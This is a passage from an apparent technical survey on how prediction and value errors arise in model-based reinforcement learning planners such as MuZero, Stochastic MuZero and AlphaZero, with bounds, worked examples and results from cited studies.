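Some predicted states could not follow from any action, like the one in which the Tug of War bases regained health. MuZero also predicts such states, because it applies the rules on legal moves only at the root of its tree. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* shows a search tree for the board game Gomoku in which a player places a stone on an occupied point. The board reconstructed from MuZero's internal state after that move is blurry, which the paper attributes to MuZero's unfamiliarity with such positions.

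A neural network learns a law of this kind only as a regularity in its data. Unless programmers add a constraint, the network's predictions can violate the law in unfamiliar states.

To detect such errors, Alrasheed and colleagues trained a second network only on real transitions. This network estimates how far a predicted state lies from the states that can follow the current one. In two simulated navigation environments, the detector's AUROC reached 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad prediction higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

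They also found that errors cluster in small parts of the image. In single-step predictions, the most suspicious fifth of the image patches contained about a third of the total error. The average error over the whole image can therefore be low even when the model has removed a wall that matters to the plan.

### The case for coverage as the root cause

Hansen and Wang argue that all three of their types of error are caused by poor *coverage*, meaning that the training data contain too few examples of the relevant states and actions. If so, the errors should be predictable, and better-chosen data should reduce them.

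They developed three warning signals that need neither the true outcome nor further training:

- The *tokenizer residual* is the change in a predicted state when the tokenizer decodes it into a picture and encodes it again. For a predicted state ẑ, it is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. An unfamiliar scene tends to change more.
- *Flow instability* measures how much a prediction is still moving late in its construction. The dynamics network starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in steps.
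- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when the network starts from different random noise.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 video sequences that they had kept out of training, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video. They also measured how well the signals identify tasks with ignored actions or diverging scenes:

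| Signal | AUROC, ignored action | AUROC, diverging scene |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals work, but for diverging scenes they add almost nothing beyond scene motion, which performs better than the tokenizer residual. The last row fits poorly with a simple version of the coverage claim, because the amount of data for a task barely predicts whether the model fails on it. However, a task can have many frames and still lack the important states. In four tasks that Hansen and Wang mapped, the tokenizer residual was highest at the edges of the region that the training data covered.

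The researchers' retraining experiments give stronger evidence because they change the data and measure the effect. In the first, the researchers sampled every task equally often instead of every frame. In the original data, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. After further training with equal sampling, all three signals fell and the picture accuracy of the predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels.

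Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. The effect on ignored actions is easier to attribute to equal sampling. The ratio of prediction error with shuffled actions to error with the correct actions rose by 0.27 when the dynamics network trained with equal sampling, but by only 0.02 when it trained for the same number of steps with the old sampling and only the tokenizer used equal sampling.

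The second experiment used the ten unseen tasks. Hansen and Wang retrained the model on 50 new episodes per task from various sources, then used it for planning. The maximum planning score is 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| Source of the new episodes | Gain over repeating the last frame (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
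| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise the tokenizer residual | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert agent | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Seeking out states where the model was likely to fail brought planning scores to about 90% of those achieved with expert or human data. In unfamiliar tasks, the model's main fault was that its tokenizer encoded the scene inaccurately. Training only the dynamics network on the random-action episodes left the predicted videos 11.29 decibels worse than a repeated frame, while training the tokenizer on them as well made the videos 2.66 decibels better than a repeated frame.

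A lower average prediction error did not guarantee better plans. Retraining on either of two data sources improved the predicted video, but planning was worse than with no retraining. The transition model may not be responsible for the drop, because the scores come from three episodes per task and the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions.

These results show that poor coverage causes many prediction errors and that well-chosen data can remove them, but they don't show that poor coverage is the only root cause. The tests took place in simulation, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings hold for real robots with noisy sensors and partly hidden surroundings. For such robots, the same action in what looks like the same state can have several outcomes.

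### Two possible outcomes, one impossible prediction

Randomness can produce the error at b2 even with unlimited data. Suppose b2 sends an enemy army down one of two roads, with equal probability. The left road is at position −1, the right road at +1, and a lake lies between them at 0. Whichever road the army takes, it threatens a base, and the agent's chance of winning is 0.3.

A deterministic transition model must predict one position, *x*. If its training minimizes the average squared error, it minimizes

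$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2 + 1$$

Predicting x = 0 gives the lowest average squared error, which is 1. Predicting either road gives an average of 2, because the prediction is exactly right half the time and off by a distance of 2, a squared error of 4, the other half. Training therefore pushes the model to predict that the army will be in the middle of the lake, which never happens.

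An army stuck in a lake would threaten neither base, so suppose the value function correctly scores that state at 0.8. The error then passes up the tree:

| Calculation | Value of b2 | Value of B | Value of A | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the values of the two real outcomes | ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| Score the average of the two outcomes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |

The value of an average state generally differs from the average value of the states, unless value changes linearly between them. A million more examples of b2 would only bring the prediction closer to 0, so the model needs a way to represent both roads.

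Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* that deterministic predictors can average valid futures into an invalid one. Their alternative, FlowWM, generates different possible futures from different random starting points. They tested it on two shapes moving in a box. When a shape hits a wall, it is equally likely to bounce normally or reverse direction. Because they could list every possible future, they could check whether each prediction matched a possible one and whether the predictions covered them all. FlowWM covered the possible futures better than deterministic models did.

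Other recent models also predict several outcomes. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) keeps a weighted set of possible next states, so a planner does not have to rely on their mean. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) predicts a distribution because hidden parts of a scene can make several futures possible even without chance events.

Randomness also makes inter-seed variance an unreliable sign of error. A correct model of b2 would send the army down different roads on different runs, so its variance would be high. A deterministic model that always put the army in the lake would have no variance, even though its prediction was wrong.

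### Stochastic MuZero

MuZero partly avoids the army-in-the-lake error because it learns to predict values and rewards instead of positions. Its internal state after b2 could encode the correct value of 0.3. But that one state has to represent both roads, so the search can't plan separate defenses for the left and right roads.

Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues addressed this limit with Stochastic MuZero, which they introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). It divides each transition into two parts:

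$$as = \varphi(s, a), \qquad c \sim \Pr(c \mid as), \qquad s' = g(as, c)$$

The *afterstate*, *as*, is the situation after the agent has acted but before the chance event, such as a backgammon board before the next roll of the dice. The model then draws a chance outcome *c*, which together with the afterstate determines the next state. During training, an encoder network maps what happened next to one of a fixed set of outcome codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is.

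The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search selects an action as in MuZero, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. In the example, b2 would have a branch for each road and an average value of 0.3, and the agent could plan a different response on each branch.

The model learned the correct number of chance outcomes for each game. In backgammon it learned 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no randomness, it reduced the possible outcomes to one.

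Stochastic MuZero performed as well as MuZero in Go and much better in 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. This suggests that MuZero's weakness in 2048 came from its deterministic model rather than from scarce data. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average score of about 510,000 points for Stochastic MuZero, comparable to the scores of other learning programs.

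Deterministic models, which predict only one next state for each action, can be a limitation even without chance events such as dice rolls. According to *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, they limit performance when the agent sees only part of its environment. Another player's choices can have the same effect. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) treated the chess opponent as part of the environment, so one move could lead to many positions. A model that allowed several outcomes beat a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of recorded games.

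Language models face this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that, when the model was not given the other players' orders, an agent's plans looked more successful inside the model than they were in the real game. Using the model to choose among possible orders helped mainly when the researchers gave it the other players' orders.

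### Predictions distorted by past choices

Another error persists even with unlimited data, because it comes from how the agent behaved while collecting the data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) illustrates it with a small problem. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0.

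The model predicts the reward from the planned actions without representing which bear appears. Suppose that in the training data the agent hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. Among the recorded hugs, the share that involved a teddy is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The model therefore predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for "visit the forest, then hug". An agent that hugs whatever it finds there actually averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Even an agent that looks first and hugs only teddies averages only 0.5, so the agent should stay at home, but planning with this model leads it to visit the forest.

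The prediction matches the data, in which hugs earned 0.85 on average, but it is wrong about what hugging would cause because the agent chose those hugs after seeing the bear. More episodes from the same agent would confirm the 0.85. Episodes in which the agent hugged or ran without regard to the bear would correct the prediction to 0.25, but Rezende and colleagues point out that such behavior explores complex environments too slowly.

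The proposed solution gives the model some of the information that the agent used to choose its action. A chance node for the two bears would also solve this example. The search could then plan to hug the teddy and run from the grizzly, and correctly value the forest at 0.5, so the agent would stay at home.

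## How prediction errors grow with depth and unfamiliar actions

A transition model can predict single steps well and still mislead a search that looks many steps ahead. The model's first input is a real state, but each later input is its own previous prediction. The resulting sequence of states is called an *imagined trajectory*.

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and no later step repairs a mistake. The chance that a whole trajectory of n steps is correct is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77% for 5 steps, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20.

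Real models can do better or worse than this. A trajectory with a wrong detail may still have the right value, and later predictions may return to realistic states. But a wrong prediction may also be unlike anything in the training data, and then the next prediction is less than 95% likely to be correct.

### From one wrong step to the next

For states described by numbers, *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound on how far an imagined trajectory can drift:

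$$e_K \le \epsilon \,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1})$$

Here e_K is the distance between the predicted state and the real one after *K* steps, and ε is the model's largest one-step error from a real state. The model's predictions from two input states are at most *L* times as far apart as the states themselves.

With a one-step error of ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.05 for L = 0.8, 0.20 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for planning. Ordinary training reduces ε, but it never gives the model its own inaccurate predictions as input.

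*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. A hit earns 10 points, plus another 10 if the bullet hits the target's bullseye, which moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone. One image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model cannot predict the bullseyes reliably, but it can predict everything else.

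Misplacing a bullseye matters, even though an agent can score well without hitting one, because it creates an image that the game would never produce. The model was not trained on such images, so it makes more errors when it predicts the next one, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. This happened even though the model had the lowest possible one-step error. Another model of the same kind made the same errors on real images but made sensible predictions from flawed ones, and it was useful for planning.

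### Training a model on its own predictions

Talvitie's remedy is to include the model's mistakes in its training data:

1. Start the real environment and the model in the same state.
2. Apply the same sequence of actions to both.
3. At each step, pair the model's imagined state with the real state that comes next.
4. Train the model to predict that real state from the imagined one.

The model thus learns to return to the real trajectory after an error. Talvitie proves that in an environment without randomness, the error on these pairs gives a tighter bound on value errors than ordinary one-step error. The proof assumes that the planner evaluates actions with rollouts that choose moves without regard to the state, for example at random.

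In Shooter with moving bullseyes, the agent learned to play well with this training and failed without it. When the bullseyes stood still, which made a perfect model possible, ordinary training worked better.

The model can also learn false rules from this method. Suppose a game begins with a coin flip and the coin then stays as it landed. Even with a perfect model, the real coin and the imagined coin will differ half the time, and the model will learn from those training pairs that tails turns into heads.

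Long training trajectories cause a similar problem even without randomness. If the targets have vanished from the imagined image but are present in the real one, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. It then makes new errors, which produce worse training pairs. In Shooter with fixed bullseyes, performance collapsed as the training trajectories grew longer. Talvitie avoided the collapse by using a separate model for each step or by keeping the trajectories short.

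During training, MuZero's dynamics function receives its own internal states as input for five steps. In robotics, *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own predictions over longer trajectories, gradually increasing their length from 1 step to 16 so that the model learned accurate single steps first.

Another option is to predict a distant state directly, by learning a separate predictor for each future step. According to *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), this partly avoids compounding error. However, a predictor for ten steps ahead needs all ten actions as input, and the number of possible action sequences grows with every added step.

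### The simulation lemma

A planner needs to know how much these errors distort the value of an action. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, gives an upper limit. It compares the value of one policy in the real environment, V(s), with the value of the same policy in the model, V̂(s). For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

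$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The terms are:

- ε_R is the model's largest error in the expected reward for one step.
- ε_T is its largest error in the probabilities of the next state, added up over all states. If the model moves 5% of the probability from one state to another, two probabilities are each wrong by 0.05, so ε_T is 0.1.
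- γ is the discount. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. With these rewards, it is also the largest possible value.

If ε_R = 0.02, ε_T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and the second is 0.09/0.02 = 4.5. The model's value could therefore be wrong by up to 4.7, on a scale where no value can exceed 10.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
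|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 497 | 83.5 |

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, so they matter more than reward errors. A longer horizon gives the model more chances to predict a wrong state, and each wrong state can distort more later rewards.

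The last row shows that the lemma can be very loose, because an error of 497 is impossible when values lie between 0 and 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the standard proof, which counts another 5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total reaches 100% at step 20. The overestimate becomes severe when ε_T is larger than 1−γ.

Their own bound uses the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. That share is at least 0.95 after one step and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, after 20, the same figure as in the simple case above. The resulting limit is

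$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter bound can hold in every case. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 5% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. Few real prediction errors distort value estimates this much, so even their bound usually overstates the error.

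Both bounds also use the model's worst error in any state, even one that the agent never visits. The survey describes another version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data instead. This version adds a second term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. A model with a small average error can therefore still be badly wrong about a new policy.

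### Shorter plans for less accurate models

If errors grow with the horizon, an agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this as a form of *overfitting*, or fitting accidents in the data that don't hold in general. They distinguish the discount that defines the agent's real goal, γ_eval, from the discount used for planning, γ.

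When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is best whatever transitions the model predicts. As γ rises, more policies can be best, depending on the predicted transitions. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best when γ is close to 1. With more candidates, chance errors in the data are more likely to make a bad policy look best.

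Suppose the agent has observed each action *n* times in each state. With probability at least 1−δ, the value it loses by planning with the estimated model is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from model errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ is therefore usually best, and the best γ rises as data accumulate.

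The formula gives the direction of this trade-off but not a useful estimate of the loss. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90 times the largest reward, and the loss can be at most 100 times that reward.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning was well below that on average, and it rose with more data.

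The same pattern appeared when UCT planned with an accurate simulator of the RockSample benchmark problem, where the inaccuracy came from running too few simulations. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

These errors came from small samples. A shorter horizon limits how far an error can spread, but it can't correct a model that is wrong about the first step. If the agent uses a value function to score the leaves, a shorter horizon also puts them closer to the root, so the decision depends more on those scores.

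### Value equivalence depends on the policy

MuZero's training for rewards and values avoids some of these problems, because an error in the background of an image doesn't matter if the values are right. The theory behind this approach defines *value equivalence* for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱. A model is value-equivalent over *k* steps if, for every policy π in Π and every function *v* in 𝒱, the quantity

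$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k v(s_k)\right]$$

is the same in the model as in the real environment.

How useful a value-equivalent model is for planning depends on the choice of Π. Suppose the agent in the small example tree has always played A. A model that is right about A and wrong about B is value-equivalent for that agent's policy, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to switch to B. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that planning is sure to find the best policy only if the model is value-equivalent for every deterministic policy. MuZero trains on actions it has played, which cover a small part of that set.

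The training objective can cause a further error in models that predict several possible outcomes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that in such models the MuZero objective penalizes both error in the predicted values and variation among them.

Suppose a move has a true probability of 0.7 of leading to a win, worth 1, and otherwise leads to a loss, worth 0. During training, the model samples an outcome, and training minimizes the average squared difference between the values of the sampled and real outcomes. A correct model samples a win 70% of the time, and its outcome differs from the real one in 42% of cases. A model that always predicts a win differs in only 30% of cases. Training therefore favors the wrong model, which values the move at 1 instead of 0.7.

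Stochastic MuZero's model can have this problem, unlike MuZero's deterministic model. Voelcker and colleagues note that Stochastic MuZero's designers did not adjust the objective for it. They correct the objective by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating how much the values vary, and subtracting that amount. They recommend training the value function with a separate, standard objective.

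### What MuZero's model learned

He et al. measured how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in three environments without randomness: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and the Atari game Breakout (bouncing a ball to break bricks). They trained 30 agents in each of the first two and 20 in Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training.

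One test isolated the transition model by comparing the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave, without using the value function.

The first test measured the model's prediction errors on the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. The longest horizon was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, as in training. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with length in all three environments. So the model was not fully value-equivalent even for the policy it should have predicted best.

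Next, they tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Prediction errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

Many unlikely action sequences are bad play, so errors in predicting their outcomes may do little harm. He et al. therefore also used models from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, including better ones. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different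 rewards. Over 50 steps, errors were much larger everywhere, but the overall pattern remained.

If a model is wrong about the value of a better policy, searching longer with the same model may never reveal that the policy is better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) makes a similar point about robot control, where even a good policy needs a world model that is accurate for that policy's actions. MuZero can still improve in small steps because each new game adds data on the actions it has begun to try.

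### Search with and without the action ranker

He and colleagues then examined how these errors affect search. They ran Monte Carlo tree search with either the learned model or the true one. With each model, they either kept MuZero's policy prior, which ranks actions, or gave every action the same prior probability, which they call *free search*. They replaced the value function with random rollouts so that its learned scores could not obscure the model's errors.

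| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search with the learned model and the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Better than the ranker alone, but much less improvement than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed | Better than the ranker alone, but much less improvement than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed | Improved with more simulations, but did not beat the ranker alone |

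The ranker helps because of how it enters the search. MuZero's selection rule picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the action's average result so far, *p* is the ranker's probability, and N counts visits. An untried action with a probability of 0.01 gets one-ninetieth of the bonus of one with a probability of 0.9. The ranker learns from the agent's earlier searches, so it favors actions that the agent often takes, which are also the actions on which the model has the most data.

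To check this explanation, He and colleagues measured the model's errors along the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole. The errors were smaller with the ranker than when all actions had equal probability. Besides saving time, the ranker therefore keeps the search where the model is more accurate, though assigning a good action a low probability can prevent the search from trying it.

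Search is supposed to find plans that are better than the agent's usual behavior, but the learned model is least reliable on plans that differ from that behavior. The ranker keeps the search close to familiar plans, but without it the agent often misjudges the new plans it considers.

The rollout test probably exaggerates the problem for MuZero in normal use. Random rollouts consist largely of unlikely actions, and in Lunar Lander they could last 128 steps, far beyond the 10 used in training. MuZero's full search, with its value function, performed substantially better than the ranker alone throughout training in all three environments.

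### When errors cancel

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that even MuZero's longest searches in Go worked about as well as searches with the exact rules. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* confirms that MuZero's predictions generally become less accurate with depth, and more so in Atari games than in board games. It also offers an explanation for why search can still work well, which is that Monte Carlo tree search uses the average value of many states, and some errors cancel in that average.

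In 9×9 Go, values averaged over 15 or 30 successive states had much smaller errors than single values, probably because the model overestimated some states and underestimated others. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction, though they stayed bounded.

Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The paper suggests accumulated value errors as a possible cause.

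These results limit but don't contradict the findings of He and colleagues. The averages come from sequences of moves that the agent played, so they don't show that errors cancel on unfamiliar plans. The model's value errors were also generally larger for positions from early in training, which the final agent rarely met.

### Bringing search and training data together

Recent work on robots supports the idea that prediction errors grow when actions are unfamiliar. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that start with random action sequences. For a four-legged robot, such a sequence sends unrelated commands to eight joints, while the training data contain coordinated steps. Averaged over three world models and four tasks, the planners reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but 42% of goals 80 steps away.

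Their system learns a numerical code for each sequence of four actions in the data. The planner searches over these codes, and a decoder turns each one into actions that suit the robot's current state. They prove a bound for a single prediction on the planner's first candidates:

$$\text{error on candidates} \le \text{error on training codes} + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

*B* is the largest possible error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of codes from the data differs from the distribution of codes that the planner tries first. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

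Success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. Both versions predicted four steps at a time and used the same planner, so the gain did not come from making fewer predictions. The gain disappeared when Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the training term that keeps the two distributions close. Unfamiliar actions therefore caused a substantial part of the failures on distant goals, though many remained.

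Crosby and colleagues also restrict the search. Their planner starts from the action an existing robot policy proposes and varies it only in directions common in recorded data. It takes over briefly when the robot stops making progress. The success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, though this gain comes from the whole system, including the training on longer trajectories.

The opposite approach is to extend the training data to cover the plans that the search proposes. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, with a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to reduce the predicted distance to a goal. In a maze task, the predicted distance fell while the real distance did not. A planner that sampled many action sequences and narrowed its search around the best showed almost no gap between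 predicted and real distance, so the gap also depends on the search method.

Agrawal and colleagues executed the adjusted plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the actual outcomes, but this did not improve the planner. It worked better to train the model on recorded examples after making the small changes to them that caused the largest prediction errors. With that training, the planner matched or beat the sampling method in about a tenth of the time. They concluded that more data alone was not enough, because the model's predictions also had to change smoothly as the planner adjusted its actions.

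## Errors in the value given to a state

An agent with a perfect transition model can still choose badly if it scores the states it predicts incorrectly. AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it search with the exact rules of the game, so they never mispredict a position. When one of them evaluates a game wrongly, the cause must be its value function, its action ranker or the limits of its search.

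### Five kinds of value error

- **Random error.** Scores scatter around the true values without any pattern.
- **Constant offset.** Every score is too high, or too low, by the same amount.
- **Error tied to a kind of position.** The value function misjudges most states that share some feature, and does well elsewhere.
- **Inconsistency.** Two states that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, get different scores.
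- **Outdated value.** The score was right when the agent learned it, but the environment has changed since.

An offset doesn't change the agent's choice if every score being compared contains the same offset. Adding 0.1 to every leaf of the example tree raises A from 0.6 to 0.7 and B from 0.3 to 0.4, so the agent still plays A. But an offset can change the choice when a search compares learned scores with exact ones. For example, if one action ends the game in a draw, which the rules score at 0.5, and another leads to an unfinished position worth 0.45, the offset raises the unfinished position's score to 0.55, and the agent chooses it over the draw even though the draw is worth more.

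### The value fault in the example tree

In the example, the value function scores the state after b2 at 0.8 instead of 0.3, so the agent plays B instead of A. Whether more search would correct this depends on how the value function scores the next states. Suppose the agent has two moves after b2, leading to states with true values of 0.3 and 0.2, and the search looks one move further along that line.

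| What the value function misjudges | Scores of the two later states | Value of b2 after deeper search | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state after b2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | A |
| Every state with a feature that all three states share | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | B |

When the error in a state's value comes from a feature that later states share, searching deeper replaces one wrong score with others that have the same error. To avoid the error, the search must continue until the feature disappears or the game ends.

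### How training produces wrong values

AlphaZero uses the final result of a self-play game as the training target for every position in that game. With few games, this leaves random error in the estimated values. If a player has a 30% chance of winning from some position, the observed win rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points over 25 games, and by about 1 over 2,500 games.

More self-play games don't remove an error that both players share. If neither player has learned how to win a certain kind of position, the side that should lose may win, and the network learns that the position is good for that side. Its scores drift toward the value of the position against an opponent with the same weaknesses. Other kinds of position rarely come up in self-play, so the network scores them using patterns it learned from other positions.

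Some agents don't wait for the final result. They use *bootstrapping*, which means training a value function partly on its own estimates. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained theirs on targets that look two steps ahead:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, v(s_{t+2})$$

Here *r* is a real reward and *v* is the network's present estimate, which counts as zero once the episode is over. If the estimate is 0.2 too high and γ is 0.95, the target is 0.95² × 0.2, or about 0.18, too high. Training therefore spreads an accidental overestimate of one state to the states that lead to it. With γ = 1, a constant offset in the estimates carries over to the targets in full, and only targets near the end of an episode, which contain real results, can start to correct it. Targets that take the highest of several noisy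 estimates also tend to be too high.

Neither kind of target requires equivalent states to get equal scores. The network learns each one from its own examples, and small differences remain.

### AlphaZero against exact solutions

In a few games, a solver can calculate the right move in every position, so researchers can check an agent's judgement directly. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, each player picks a square of a rectangular board and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses.

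| Game | Moves that matched the solver in full games | Matches in random positions | Lost positions that the same player went on to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 33 of 56 | 117 of 814 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 | 15 of 487 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 | 21 of 484 |

The last column shows how self-play makes value targets inaccurate. In Connect Four, players went on to win from 14.4% of lost positions because their opponents failed to exploit the advantage. If similar positions end in a win (+1) 14.4% of the time and in a loss (−1) otherwise, the score that best fits the data is 0.144 − 0.856, or about −0.71, when the correct value is −1. These counts come from games the agents played after training, so the rate during training may have been different.

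The percentages in the table measure moves, however, and a wrong move need not come from a wrong value. Kong and colleagues also trained a version whose move probabilities were learned partly from the solver's best moves, with the value targets unchanged. Its match rate in full games rose to 84.9% in Connect Four, 94.8% on the 9×10 Chomp board and 100% on the 10×11 board. The action ranker, or the network layers it shares with the value function, must therefore have caused a good part of the original failures. The agent that reached 100% on the 10×11 board still found the right move in only 29 of 35 random positions on that board.

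The agents also trained on few games, with 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp agent and 14,000 for each Connect Four agent, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero in chess (Joshi, 2025, *Search-contempt*). Some of the errors might disappear with longer training. On the square Chomp boards, where the first player can win by leaving an L shape and then mirroring every reply, the same training was enough for the agents to play correctly on every winning turn of the recorded games.

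Kong and colleagues kept the search budget fixed, so it is unknown whether deeper search would have corrected the mistakes. Strong programs were already known to fall short of perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts that two top programs for the board game Awari, which people had assumed to be almost perfect, played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Contradictory scores in chess

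Chess is unsolved, so testers don't know the correct value of most positions, but they can look for scores that contradict each other. If a tester swaps the colors and mirrors the board, the position is the same for the player to move, so its score should be too. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied such checks to the engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found that it sometimes gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards. The engine was using tree search, so search had not removed every contradiction. An engine can force agreement by averaging its scores over the equivalent boards, but the average will still be wrong if those scores are all too high or all too low.

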